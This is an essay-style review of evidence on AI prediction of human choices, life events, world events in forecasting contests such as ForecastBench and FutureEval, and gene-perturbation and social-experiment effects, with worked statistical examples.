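### Does Centaur model thought?

Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it could do well by using patterns in those choices, such as alternating between two buttons. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, reports that Centaur beat psychologists' models even without any description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did. When Liu and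 Ding removed everything except the letters of past choices, Centaur beat those models in two of the four experiments. But it did best with the original text, so it was also using the rest of that text.

Four experiments is a small sample. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

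share remaining = (ln k − loss with text removed) / (ln k − loss with full text)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the loss from guessing. On average, 84 percent of the advantage remained without the instructions. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone are therefore not enough in most of these experiments. But the drop may overstate how much the models rely on the missing details, because text full of vague phrases is also unlike their training data.

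Oh and Gobet found a clearer weakness when they tested their 14 models on 18 new experiments. Only three did better than the best ordinary language model in the study, though all 14 had beaten it on familiar experiments. Larger models adapted better to the new experiments, so Centaur might do better. But its success with magic carpets doesn't show that it can predict choices in every experiment.

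Other critics object that even perfect prediction would not explain how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could probably learn to predict people with such memories just as well, so its accurate predictions don't rule out any theory of how memory works. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times.

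Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* But their original paper partly addresses the objection about explanation by showing how a good predictor can help researchers find a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. A language model generated the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted people's choices worse than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and saw that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. They changed the rule to a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted as well as Centaur.

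Unlike Centaur, the new rule is an explanation that psychologists can test. Orr's objection still applies to the claim that Centaur itself is a step towards a theory of the mind, but its creators can reasonably use it to find out how much a theory leaves unexplained.

Many of the same researchers found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes it behave less like people in experiments, and that this effect is growing in newer models. This may be one reason Park's simulated players were too good at earning money.

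### Predicting the course of a life

A person's next choice in an experiment usually comes within seconds and from a short list, whereas predicting a life means forecasting events years ahead that depend on other people and on luck. The Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020, gave many teams of researchers years of data about American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as children's school grades and evictions. Complex models were barely more accurate than simple ones. Researchers who later interviewed some of the families concluded that such outcomes would often be unpredictable even with large data sets and complex methods.

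Training on much more data might improve predictions. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on official records of six million Danes. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It predicted deaths and aspects of personality better than other models trained on the same data. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the histories of about 65,000 people also beat traditional models across 18 tasks.

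A large contest in the Netherlands gave less encouraging results. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict, from data up to 2020, which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part used a survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and the other used official registers covering nearly six million.

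The contest scored models by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) and recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best survey model had 91 percent precision and 66 percent recall, which gives an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had 55 percent precision and 64 percent recall.

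| Model | F1 on registers | F1 on survey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula with basic facts (age, sex, children, partner, education) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Simple formula with people's stated plans to have children | – | 0.64 |
| Life2vec, fine-tuned | 0.57 | – |
| Language model, fine-tuned | 0.57 | – |
| Best model (decision trees) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The formula that uses basic facts is a weak baseline. It predicted a birth only when the chance was above 50 percent, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave the best F1. Predicting a child for everyone would have scored an F1 of 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey. The formula that uses people's stated plans is a better test, and only 38 percent of the survey models beat it.

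The survey and register scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues compared the two best models on the same people, the register model still did worse, even though it was trained on about four million people and the survey model on fewer than a thousand with known outcomes. The registers had no record of whether people wanted a child.

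### Missing data and chance

Suppose 100 women have identical records, and 40 of them will have a child within three years. A model must make the same prediction for all of them. The best yes-or-no prediction is that none will have a child, which is wrong for 40 of them.

Suppose that 50 of the women want a child soon, that 80 percent of those 50 will have one, and that none of the other women will. A model with data on who wants a child can predict births for those 50 and make only ten errors. Missing data therefore caused 30 of the original 40 errors. If the last ten depend only on chance in conception and pregnancy, no model can remove them, because two women with the same wishes, records and chance of conceiving can still have different outcomes. This is called irreducible error.

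Sivak and colleagues simulated a population to estimate how much this kind of chance matters. Whether people tried to conceive depended only on their age, whether they had a partner and whether they wanted a child. Conception in a given month, miscarriage and failed contraception were matters of chance. A model that knew all three facts about everyone scored 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey if failed contraception caused 1 percent of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17 percent. In the same two cases, it scored 0.96 and 0.88 on the registers.

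The best survey model therefore scored 0.10 to 0.18 below the limit set by chance in reproduction, and the best register model scored 0.29 to 0.37 below it. Much of the difference between the two is probably due to data the register lacks, since people's stated plans were so useful in the survey. Training on more people with the same kind of data would hardly help, because the register model gained little beyond about 100,000 examples and very different methods reached similar scores. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both kinds of data. The teams worked in 2024, so newer models might get more out of the same records.

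Missing data explains only part of the remaining gap. A couple may separate or lose their jobs in 2022, and there may have been nothing recorded by 2020 that could predict it. The simulation left out such events, so the true limit is probably lower. But some of what it treated as chance may depend on genes or health, which better data could reveal.

Chance matters less when a model only has to predict rates. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health histories of 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical research project. It uses a person's past illnesses to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, about as accurately as existing models for single diseases. Its developers also tested it on 1.9 million Danes without retraining.

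If 1,000 people each have an independent 10 percent risk of a disease, usually between about 80 and 120 of them will get it. That range is precise enough for a health service to plan how many beds it needs, much as Halley's odds were precise enough for pricing annuities. But even if the 10 percent figure is exactly right, none of those people can use it to work out whether they will fall ill.

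## Can AI forecast events in the world?

A single outcome can't show whether a 10 percent forecast was right, whether it concerned a woman falling ill or a finance minister resigning by June. But researchers can score a forecaster's record over a few hundred such forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

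Brier score = (p − result)²

A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters do best on this measure by giving their honest opinion. If the true chance of an event is t, someone who says p can expect a score of

t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The first part is irreducible error. If an event has a true chance of 30 percent, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. The second part is zero only when the forecast p equals the true chance t, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

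A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, by the forecasting site Metaculus, the answer to 33 percent of the yes-or-no questions in a 2026 tournament on the site was "yes". Someone who answered 33 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have had a Brier score of 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent.

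Some questions are much easier than others, so a forecaster's score means little on its own. Researchers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust their scores for difficulty.

### How a forecasting system works

A language model's own knowledge stops when its training data ends, so forecasting systems put the model in a harness that takes it through some research first. The question might be, for example, whether a finance minister will resign in the next three months.

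The system first splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the minister has lost the party's support and whether a budget vote is coming up. It then searches the news for each and discards old or irrelevant articles. The company Cassi AI's system works this way, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the Brier score of another system, AIA Forecaster, became 3.6 times worse in a live test without searching the news.

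Next, the system estimates the base rate, which is how often this kind of event happens. If eight finance ministers have resigned in the past 20 years, the base rate for a three-month period is eight in 80, or 10 percent. The system then adjusts for the news. In the prompt for its own simple bots, Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be yes, and one way it could be no. Metaculus also reminds the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

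The system repeats the forecast several times, often with different models, and combines the results. If five runs give 15, 18, 20, 25 and 40 percent, the median is 20 percent, and the outlying 40 has little effect on it.

Finally, the system may correct for errors in its past forecasts. A common method works on the odds:

new odds = c × (old odds)^b

The constants b and c come from fitting the formula to questions with known answers. Suppose the system has been too cautious, and the best fit is b = 1.5 and c = 1. Odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) then become 1 to 8 (11 percent). If the system has been overconfident, b is below 1, which moves forecasts towards 50 percent. Metaculus found that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. Many developers also stop their bots from going too near 0 or 100 percent, because an extreme forecast on one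 misread question can outweigh months of good forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a trial in which a system from FutureSearch forecast whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a 7 percent chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human expert gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was interpreted. All three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, but the speed is an advantage. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, though he had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

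### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can also train a model to forecast. They give it a past question and news from before the answer came out, then reward it according to how close its probability was to the result. Metaculus reports that a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Lightning Rod had a Brier score of 0.179 on questions it hadn't trained on, while an ordinary model about seven times its size scored 0.211. Another company, Mantic, trained an open model until it forecast about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

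The reward for forecasting is noisy. A correct answer in mathematics is always scored as correct, but someone who correctly gives an event a 90 percent chance will still look badly wrong one time in ten. A model therefore needs many questions, each with a clear answer, to learn much from the results.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. A set of 500 yes-or-no questions comes out every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from public statistics. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later, and another was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. The rest are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. One was whether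 fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, and the superforecasters had 0.081. GPT-4.5's error was 60 percent lower than that of always saying 50 percent, and the superforecasters' was 68 percent lower. Models had already overtaken the general public. At the same rate of improvement, they would catch up with the superforecasters in about November 2026 (95 percent confidence interval: December 2025 to January 2028).

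By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. The best of these systems was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results.

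"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41 percent of the time. The test could easily miss a small real difference.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a separate contest, FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. Spring's questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by 15 March. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

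score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60 percent, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 49 percent, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it just over 59 percent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season, and the intervals come from Metaculus:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
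|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then nearly caught up. The summer difference between the two teams is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be better.

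The professionals did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but the overall result was close because the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the others, though there were too few of each kind to be sure.

Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Matching the professionals takes a combination of forecasts from good bots. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the score fell to −12.08.

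### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest of about 50 questions that runs several times a year. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. By late August, according to de Neufville, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won a seasonal Cup for the first time. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI winning that summer at 15 percent, which gives them a Brier score of 0.72 on that question.

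The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because luck matters a lot over 50 questions and many entrants barely take part. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people, and also 33rd against only the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. The winning systems are much more elaborate than this bot, but they too are competing mostly against people who aren't trying very hard.

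### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions in teams. Today's AI systems have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on how the questions' difficulty is adjusted for. Superforecasters can also now use AI for research, so they may have improved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

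The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. No results seem to have come out by early December.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to FutureEval, where professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season, have three days for each question, and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's results as evidence that people were still well ahead. That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, but Metaculus has since published the two near-ties.

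Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises another problem. AI developers can enter many systems, while the superforecasters had one attempt, so the best AI entry will look better than it is. Metaculus avoids this by choosing its bot team based on performance on questions that the professionals don't answer.

### Questions that reward looking things up

A model that can read a century of temperature records in seconds has an advantage on a question about next month's temperature. Good Judgment argues that this advantage also affects market questions, which include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. But its clients usually want to know about new risks with little data.

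De Neufville replies, in effect, that looking things up is a larger part of forecasting than he used to think. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do the analysis. This is a good defence of the systems, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast when there is little to look up. The FutureEval results are a little more helpful here because people write the questions, many of which are about politics, law or company decisions.

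### Can the systems beat the market price?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies about a 30 percent chance. ForecastBench shows many systems the current price, and Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

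*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of data up to 11 August, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was reliably more accurate after correcting for the number of entries. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, looked clearly better than the price, but luck alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that might have been as good as the price.

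Dominus gives the superforecasters and Cassi's system more credit than the rest because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which had attracted attention by doing well on many of the same questions.

The test was also slightly harsher than it sounds, because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, about ten days newer than the price the systems saw. On the main leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries beat the older price, but Dominus didn't test how many were merely lucky.

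Copying the market prices makes the comparison with superforecasters less informative, because two forecasters who start from a good price will end up with similar scores. The comparison is still fair, since the superforecasters saw the prices too. Half of the market questions also had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which left little to disagree about.

ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without a market price, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. With the price, they scored 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. Those models couldn't search the news, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best systems would do without a price. FutureEval is better evidence, although bots there may still find a market on the same subject.

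Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test of AI forecasts of the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI put it below 90 percent. The superforecasters were right, but forecasting 100 percent instead of 90 improves the Brier score on a single decision by only 0.01. The central bank makes about eight such decisions a year, so it would take a long time to show a reliable advantage.

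### Backtests and trading profits

The *Financial Times* test was a backtest, in which an AI system forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests give quick results, but the answers can leak. The model's training data may include the outcome, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't work well. Metaculus cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which measured a 52 percent gap in Brier score when researchers told models to answer as if they had no information about the outcome. Search engines also get dates wrong, so an article that seems to predate an event may reveal the result.

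AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest on ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of its search results, which could explain this small lead. Their live test covered only 64 markets, too few to tell whether the system was more or less accurate than the market.

Careful backtests can still be useful. Lightning Rod and Mantic used backtests with strict cut-off dates, and both companies have since done well in live contests. The main evidence for parity doesn't depend on backtests, because ForecastBench and FutureEval use questions about events that haven't happened yet.

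Trading profits would be strong evidence that AI can forecast events if anyone could check them. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of one company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his system was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Both claims come from people with a product to sell, and traders whose bots lost everything are less likely to talk about it.

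If the stories are true, they don't contradict Dominus. ForecastBench scores a system on every question, while a trader can ignore most markets and bet only where the price looks wrong. If a contract costs 40 cents and the event has a 50 percent chance, each contract earns 10 cents on average before fees. A fast system can look for such mispriced contracts in hundreds of small markets that few people watch. The first founder admitted that he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

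### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people. They think trained people are already close to the limit because most of the remaining error is irreducible.

Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this near-tie, but we would also see one if AI were passing the human level on its way up. The next few seasons of FutureEval should help show which explanation is right. If the bots stay level with the professionals while the underlying models keep improving, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right, at least about this kind of question. De Neufville expects further gains, partly because some current failures are mundane. For example, forecasting systems still can't open some web pages that people read easily.

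### Questions somebody thought to ask

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers were due within weeks or months. All the questions in the spring FutureEval had answers by May. Each question must also be precise enough that strangers will agree on the answer, which rules out much of what people worry about. Even the question about colds may never get a clear answer, because the United States doesn't routinely count colds.

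Forecasting contests are closer to a stereotyped situation than they look. An election or a war may be unlike any before it, but the contest supplies thousands of past questions, fairly quick feedback and a simple score. This has probably helped developers improve their systems so quickly. Forecasts for 2040 have none of these advantages, and Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI progress has surprised even the best forecasters, both human and AI.

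Somebody also has to think of the right question to ask. A restaurant owner could get accurate forecasts of food prices and interest rates and still go out of business because the council digs up her street for a year. A forecasting system could probably have warned her about the roadworks if she had asked. AI systems can suggest questions, but none of these contests scores them on whether they suggest the right ones.

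Many of the questions that matter most to a decision are conditional. For example, a town council considering a merger for its hospital could get a good forecast of whether the merger will go through by next spring, but it would rather know what will happen to patients if it does.

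## Can AI predict the effects of treatments and policies?

If the council merges its hospital, it will never see how patients would have fared without the merger, so nobody can fully check a forecast of the merger's effect. Other interventions are easier to repeat. Biologists can turn down a gene in thousands of cells and leave thousands more alone, and psychologists can show one message to half their participants and another to the rest. Experiments like these have produced enough results to test whether AI can predict the effects of an action.

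### What a cell does when a gene changes

Human cells have roughly 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. The more active a gene is, the more RNA copies of it the cell contains. Biologists can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one gene up or down and then count the RNA from all the others. A model has to predict those counts without the experiment.

There are about 200 million possible pairs of genes, and each may have different effects in different types of cell, so laboratories can't test them all. A good model could also help researchers choose drugs. Drugs are meant to push diseased cells towards a healthier state, but about 90 percent of them fail in clinical trials, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

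Several research groups have trained large neural networks on gene activity in millions of single cells, hoping that the networks would learn how genes affect one another. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with some deliberately simple formulas. They used data from a line of cancer cells in which other researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. One of the formulas just added up the two separate effects:

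activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

Activities are given as logarithms. If a third gene's activity is normally 5, but 6 with A alone and 5.5 with B alone, the formula predicts 6.5 with both. It uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

The most interesting pairs are those where the formula fails, because the two genes must be interacting. But none of the models was better at finding these interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change.

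The researchers also tested genes that nobody had altered in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a prediction that simply used the average response to the genes altered in the training set. The most accurate method was a small linear model that had learned about each altered gene from experiments on a different cell line. Pretraining on records of undisturbed cells helped only a little, as one would expect, since those records show which genes tend to be active together but not what happens when one is altered.

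Three of the seven models were not designed for this task, and all the data came from cancer cells. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the code, so careless use of the models is unlikely to explain the results.

### Did the tests reward the average?

Other researchers blamed the way these tests score predictions. Suppose altering any gene puts a cell under stress, and stress changes the activity of the same 500 genes every time. A model that always predicts this stress response will match the measured changes quite well, even though it can't tell the effects of altering one gene from those of altering another. *Diversity by Design* (2025) shows that such shared changes inflate a standard correlation score. It also argues that models are pushed towards predicting the average because most genes barely respond, and that giving more weight to the genes that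 do respond improves training.

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, conclude that the negative findings stem largely from the scores rather than the models. Slides from EMBL (2025), the European laboratory where Huber works, acknowledge that shared changes inflate the correlation. But this inflation can't explain why the additive formula did best, because the formula also had the smallest plain error.

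Later results have not settled the argument. Viñas Torné and colleagues found in *Systema* that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten data sets. In November 2026, *The Delta Gap* reported that a simple linear model still beat every deep model tested. Another method in the paper looked up the known responses to similar genes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the real changes. The correlation rose to 0.592 when the researchers used the true answers to pick the most similar genes. The existing experiments therefore contain a lot of useful information, but the models can't yet identify the relevant ones.

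### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run a public contest on this problem since 2025. In the first year, teams trained models on the effects of turning down some genes in human embryonic stem cells, then predicted the effects of turning down others. Almost all the models had a larger average error than a baseline that predicted the average cell. The winning team added simple statistics to its neural network, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Teams also found they could raise one of the scores by exaggerating their predicted changes.

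Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, scored on six measures. Teams received a list of genes and data on undisturbed cells from unfamiliar cell lines, and had to predict the effect of turning down each gene. Arc chose this task because many important cells, such as rare or diseased ones, are hard to experiment on.

DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition with a score of 0.4399. FlowState came second with 0.3348, and the five teams after it were all within 0.02 of that score. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. FlowState was a team of two independent researchers who had cleaned up and combined 222 public data sets.

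All the leading teams whose methods are known started with results from real experiments on other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. They could do this because 298 of the 300 genes already appeared in data from two other cell lines. Even Xaira Therapeutics, which came third with a model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined its model's output with measured results.

The models adjusted their predictions too little between cell lines. When the same gene is turned down in different cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the best models predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical experiment significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models didn't yet add much to a measurement from another cell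 line.

CellGemma, a newer model from Google DeepMind and its partners, does better than simply predicting the average response. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles and then on experiments with 15,905 drugs, gene changes and other interventions. The model predicts how a response will differ from the average one, so it can't do well just by learning the average. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49 percent of the signal recoverable from such noisy data, compared with 33 percent for the average response and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

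The researchers also used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for any that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. Some of the suggested compounds worked in the laboratory, although the effects varied between cell lines. As with protein designs, laboratories can test these suggestions, so they can be useful even if many are wrong.

### Experiments on people

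A model can predict the effect of a treatment on a group without being very good at predicting individuals. Suppose 42 percent of people support a new bus lane, and 48 percent do after reading an argument for it. A model that overestimates support by ten points in both cases will predict 52 and 58 percent, which still gives the correct effect of six points. Simulated people who are poor copies of real ones may therefore be good enough for choosing which argument to test.

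*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that tested how well GPT-4 could predict the results of social-science experiments. GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of experiments, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 had simply read the results.

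A model can predict the relative strength of treatments correctly but get the size of their effects wrong. If three messages change opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, predictions of 4, 8 and 12 correlate perfectly with the results but are all twice as large. Such predictions are good enough for picking the best message, but not for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost. If a model consistently overestimates effects, researchers can use past experiments to measure by how much and scale its predictions down.

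In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a language model predicted effects that were on average 13.2 times as large as those observed in the experiments. However, the participants in those experiments were also language models, so the figure doesn't show how far off a model's predictions about people would be.

Field experiments test interventions in everyday life, for instance by sending two versions of a letter to people who owe a fine. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built a system that predicted the results of 276 such experiments with 78 percent accuracy. It was less accurate on experiments that involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, some of which may have been in the model's training data, so its accuracy on new experiments could be lower.

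Training a language model on past experiments helps it predict how people will respond in new ones. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a small open model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not been trained on, its predicted spread of answers was 26 percent closer to people's actual answers than before fine-tuning, and 13 percent closer than that of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

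### Simulating groups

Policies are often decided in meetings, so it would be useful to predict how a treatment affects a group that discusses it. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o playing the participants. The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, whether they see an incident as more hostile when more people die, and whether they like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

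For participants who decided alone, the simulations predicted the right direction in all three experiments. For groups, where participants either discussed the question as equals or advised a leader, they predicted the right direction in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time, so the group result is weak evidence by itself. The original experiments also date from 2022 and test well-known biases that GPT-4o's training data probably covered.

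Zhu and colleagues also tried using the simulations to improve estimates from small groups of real people. In simplified form, the method is

estimate = real effect in the sample + λ × (simulated effect in the population − simulated effect in the sample)

The weight λ is lower when the simulated answers predict the real ones poorly. Suppose a message changes the opinions of 200 student volunteers by 9 points. A simulation of the same students gives 16 points, and a simulation of the whole country gives 14. With λ = 1, the estimate for the country is 9 + (14 − 16) = 7 points. The simulation exaggerates both effects, but the estimate uses only the difference between them. In the study, this kind of correction sometimes improved the estimate when the real sample overrepresented certain groups.

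### If the Democrats win, will the economy suffer?

Researchers can't assign election winners at random, so people who want to know what effect an election result would have often ask for a conditional forecast, which predicts one event assuming that another occurs. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the US economy will do badly in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and the bad economy might then continue.

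Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the economy is bad by election day. The Democrats win 75 percent of the time if it is bad and 25 percent of the time if it isn't. Whoever wins, the chance of a slump the next year is 70 percent if the economy was already bad and 30 percent otherwise. Then

P(slump | Democrats win) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60

P(slump | Republicans win) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

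P(slump | do(either result)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

Both conditional forecasts are correct, and an investor who sees the election result could use them. But a voter who took the 20-point gap as a reason to vote Republican would be mistaken, because in this example the winner has no effect on the economy. The voter needs a causal forecast, which is a forecast of the effect of the result itself.

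A real forecast can go wrong in the same way. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI disaster at about 62 percent if the US passed a law to pause the training of frontier models before the end of 2026, and 8 percent if it didn't. Claude explained that Congress would pass such a law so quickly only after a severe shock, which would probably involve serious damage. It didn't think the law itself would cause a disaster.

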